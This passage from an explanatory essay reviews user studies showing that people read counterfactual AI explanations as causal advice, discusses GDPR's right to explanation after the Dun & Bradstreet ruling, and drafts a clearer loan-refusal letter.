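| Prediction and explanation | .36 | below .001 |
| Control and explanation | .002 | below .001 |

Learning about the prediction changed how well people thought the factors predicted salary, and the explanations had no significant further effect on that judgment. But they made people more willing to recommend acting on most of the factors, though not on the degree or the sector, which people already recommended strongly without an explanation.

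The study found no clear sign that the explanation group raised their expectations, which weakens one possible defense of the participants. The prediction group knew only that the system used the factors, while the explanation group learned that each factor could change the prediction by itself. That suggests a stronger correlation, which is some evidence of a cause, but people who reasoned this way should also have raised their expectations.

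The effect was small, with a person's group accounting for about 3% of the variation in recommendations (eta squared = 0.03). This eta squared matches the reported test only if the test treated all 837 answers, nine from each person, as separate observations. One person's answers tend to resemble each other, and ignoring this usually makes p-values too small. The large differences between factors, which affect every group alike, have the opposite effect, so the p-values are only a rough guide.

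### Adding a note about correlation

The second experiment repeated the first with 271 people and tested a possible remedy. Half of each group also read a note, once at the start and again before the questions. The explanation group's note said that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause it, and that the explanations also described correlations, not the actual causes of higher salaries. The prediction group's note left out the point about explanations, and the control group's note did not mention AI.

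Among people who did not see a note, those who read explanations again gave stronger recommendations than those who saw only the prediction, but the evidence was weaker this time (p = .02 in the paper's table of comparisons). The paper's text gives that p-value for a different pair of groups. Among people who read explanations, the note lowered recommendations (p = .01) to a level not significantly different from that of people who saw only the prediction (p = .63).

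The note may not have removed every unjustified causal belief. In this experiment, the prediction alone raised recommendations above those of the control group, and the explanation group's recommendations stayed above the control group's even with the note. The note made no significant difference in the prediction group, possibly because that group's version did not include the sentence about explanations, but the experiment did not test that sentence separately.

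A general warning also does not identify which correlations are causal. Tešić and Hahn report that recommendations in the explanation group were lower with the note for almost all the factors. This is clearly an improvement for an office plant, but the same warning could put people off good advice about a factor that really does raise salaries.

### One domain and an invented system

Participants were randomly assigned to read the explanations or not, so the experiments are good evidence that the explanations changed the recommendations. It is harder to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere, because the researchers invented both the AI system and its explanations. According to the explanations, any one of nine changes, including buying a plant, would have moved Tom's predicted salary above £30,000. A real model would be unlikely to produce such a set, and participants may have found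 some of the explanations hard to believe. More believable explanations might have had a larger effect.

Salary is also a subject most people already have opinions about. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in less familiar areas, because the explanations raised recommendations even for factors that people thought had little to do with salary. The prediction is reasonable, but they did not test it. A patient reading about a blood marker might have no opinion to weigh against the explanation, or might leave the matter to a doctor.

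The participants also had nothing to lose by recommending a smart watch to an imaginary friend, and for some factors the question told them to assume that Tom had the time and money. Applicants deciding whether to change jobs would probably think harder. They would also want useful advice, which might make them more inclined to read the explanation as advice.

The wording of the explanations is the most important detail for a lender. Every explanation said that the AI system would have given a different answer, but people still drew conclusions about the real world. Naming the model makes an explanation accurate but does not prevent this mistake.

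### When the model follows the real mechanism

Reading an explanation as causal does little harm when the model calculates its output in roughly the way the outcome comes about. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) studied such a case by showing 127 people a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula based on units drunk, drinking time, body weight, gender and whether the person had a full stomach.

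Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also read a counterfactual explanation, for example that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit. A second group read a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that John was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

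| Group | Correct answers | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People who read counterfactual explanations predicted the app's answers more accurately than the control group, by about two questions in 40. Compared with people who read causal explanations, they were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the app more, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Neither group differed significantly from the control group in satisfaction or trust.

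These explanations did not mention the app and stated that John himself would have been under the limit. That is nearly harmless here, because drinking less does lower blood alcohol, and the formula reflects this. If the lender used the same form and wrote "you would have been a good borrower", it would be making a claim about repayment that its search cannot support.

Warren and colleagues also found that people judged the effect of yes-or-no features, such as a full stomach, better than that of numerical ones, such as weight. Practice improved accuracy only for the yes-or-no features. This held in all three groups, so the explanations did not cause it. But it suggests that applicants may find an explanation about income harder to apply than one about whether they have a guarantor.

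### User studies from 2026

Two 2026 studies examine related questions, although neither repeats the salary experiment. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about three kinds of explanation, including a counterfactual, for a decision on raising a credit card limit. Participants generally understood what an explanation stated. But when asked for information it did not contain, they often answered from an assumption they had made up about how the explanation worked, without noticing that the information was missing.

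Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct these mistakes. The team then built a chatbot that points out what the current explanation cannot show, and why, before offering one that answers the question. In an online test with 316 people, this made participants significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation did not support. The test used feature-importance rankings and plots of how the prediction changes with a single feature, rather than counterfactual explanations. It therefore only indirectly supports stating a counterfactual explanation's limits alongside it, but the result fits well with that of the correlation note.

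In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model. Each participant saw either a counterfactual with a single value for each feature, a counterfactual with a range of values, a ranking of features, or no explanation. Participants who saw ranges came closer to the true price than those who saw no explanation, while those who saw single values did not do significantly better than that group (p = .079). The results for the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the evidence that ranges beat single values is weak, although the paper describes ranges as clearly superior.

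In the next task, participants saw only the features of a house and estimated both its true price and the price the model would predict. No explanation made a significant difference to either estimate. Predicting the model's price is the more direct test of whether people understand the model. In a final task, people who had seen ranges were more likely to let the model decide instead of relying on their own judgement, but only when they had full information about the house.

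Röber and colleagues also report that in earlier studies, people consistently said counterfactual explanations helped them, but tests of their understanding only sometimes showed an improvement. A lender therefore can't assume that applicants who are satisfied with its explanation have understood it.

### What European law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the EU explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

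A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment, and the agency objected that this would reveal a trade secret. The agency had given her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. In 2019 an Austrian court held that this was too little information.

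The explanation also seemed to be wrong. According to the information CK received, her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal was the opposite. When she tried to enforce the 2019 decision, a court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The court then asked the Court of Justice how much disclosure the law required.

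The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The explanation must enable a person to understand which of their data were used in the decision. This requirement goes further than Wachter and colleagues' 2017 reading of the law.

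The Court then came close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. It suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her personal data "would have led to a different result". This is an option for the national court, not a general rule, and the formal answer at the end of the judgment does not repeat it. The words "to what extent" may also call for more than one example, because a single counterfactual about income would show one change that was large enough, but not how the result responds to smaller changes or to changes in other data.

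The "result" in this passage is the credit profile. Suppose the agency's procedure gives higher scores to people at some addresses, and CK would have passed with a different address. Telling her so would describe the procedure accurately and could meet the standard the Court suggested. It would not imply that moving would make her better able to pay €10 a month, and the Court was not deciding whether she was creditworthy. The Court explained that this right mainly exists to let people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which requires knowing how the agency reached its result.

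Under the judgment, the right to see personal data and check that it is correct is also separate from the right to an explanation. The first comes from the opening words of Article 15(1) of the GDPR, and the second from point (h) of the same paragraph. An organisation that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests in each case.

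### Whether the law changed in 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included changes to the GDPR. The civil rights network EDRi (2026) warned that the package would let organisations refuse access requests, or charge for them, if the requests were not exclusively for data protection purposes. That could affect an applicant who wants their data to challenge a refused loan. The EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection authorities, also objected to defining abusive requests by their purpose, and asked for the proposed changes on automated decisions to be clarified.

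The member states' first draft in early 2026 appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, which covers automated decisions, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament must still adopt its own position and then negotiate a final text before any of the changes become law (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). On 17 November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as planned in an article listed under *Digitaler Omnibus*. The articles that the Court interpreted in 2025 therefore still applied in mid-November 2026.

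### Rewriting the loan explanation

The loan applicant from the earlier sections has an income of £30,000 and savings of £2,000, which give a score of 0.5, and the lender requires 0.8. A typical explanation would be:

> We would have approved your loan if your income had been £45,000.

This sentence could be about the applicant's actual earnings, and it could be a promise. The lender can begin by naming the model and the record:

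> Our scoring model would have approved your application if the income on it had been £45,000.

The sentence is now limited to what the search established. The reason for this change is accuracy, since none of the studies above tested it separately. All of Tešić and Hahn's explanations named the AI system, so their results show that naming it is not enough to prevent the mistake. They don't show whether leaving it out would have made the mistake more common. Warren and colleagues' explanations left out the app, but comparing the two studies doesn't settle the question because they differed in subject and in what they measured.

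The next addition is what the search held constant:

> Our scoring model would have approved your application if it had listed an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, with every other entry the same.

The condition that all other inputs stay the same follows from the definition of a counterfactual explanation. An applicant who is thinking of changing jobs can also learn from it that the number may not apply if their years of employment change too. None of these studies tested whether readers notice the condition or understand why it matters.

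The lender could also replace "£45,000" with "at least £45,000". That is correct for this applicant because the model's score always rises with income. If the model's decision boundary were irregular, the lender would first have to check that the model would also approve the application at higher incomes. Röber and colleagues' results give some support for stating a range, although their task was to estimate house prices.

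The next change is to add the model version and a date, because lenders retrain their models. These details also help people contest decisions. CK received an explanation that did not match the assessment behind her refusal, and a version number would make such a mismatch easier to spot. This change, too, is based on argument, not a user study.

Finally, the lender should separate checking the data from deciding what to do next, because only the second requires causal knowledge. The judgment gives this separation legal support by treating access to the data and an explanation of the decision as different rights. The separation's effect on readers has not been tested.

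With a version of the correlation note added, the full explanation might read:

> On 3 March 2026, version 4 of our scoring model gave your application a score of 0.5. We lend at 0.8 or above. Version 4 would have given at least 0.8 if the income on your application had been at least £45,000 instead of £30,000 and every other entry had stayed the same. Please check that £30,000 is correct. If it is not, send us proof and we will run version 4 again with the right figure. You can also ask a member of staff to review the decision. The £45,000 figure is not advice to increase your income before you apply again, because earning more could change other entries on your application and we may be using a different model by then. Our model learned from patterns in past loans, which do not show that a higher income would make you more likely to repay.

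The last two sentences have the best evidence behind them, since a similar note reduced unjustified recommendations in the salary experiment. But that note had different wording and a different subject, and participants saw it repeatedly, while a lender's applicants would probably read theirs once. If the lender has good evidence about what helps people repay, it should replace the warning in the third paragraph with that evidence.

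The complete letter is much longer than the sentence it replaces, and some applicants will read only the figure of £45,000. A lender could test whether the letter helps by randomly choosing which applicants receive it and which receive the short sentence. It could then ask both groups whether the model would accept a new application after a job change, and whether a higher income would make them more likely to repay. It could also count how many people in each group found and corrected a mistake in their records.
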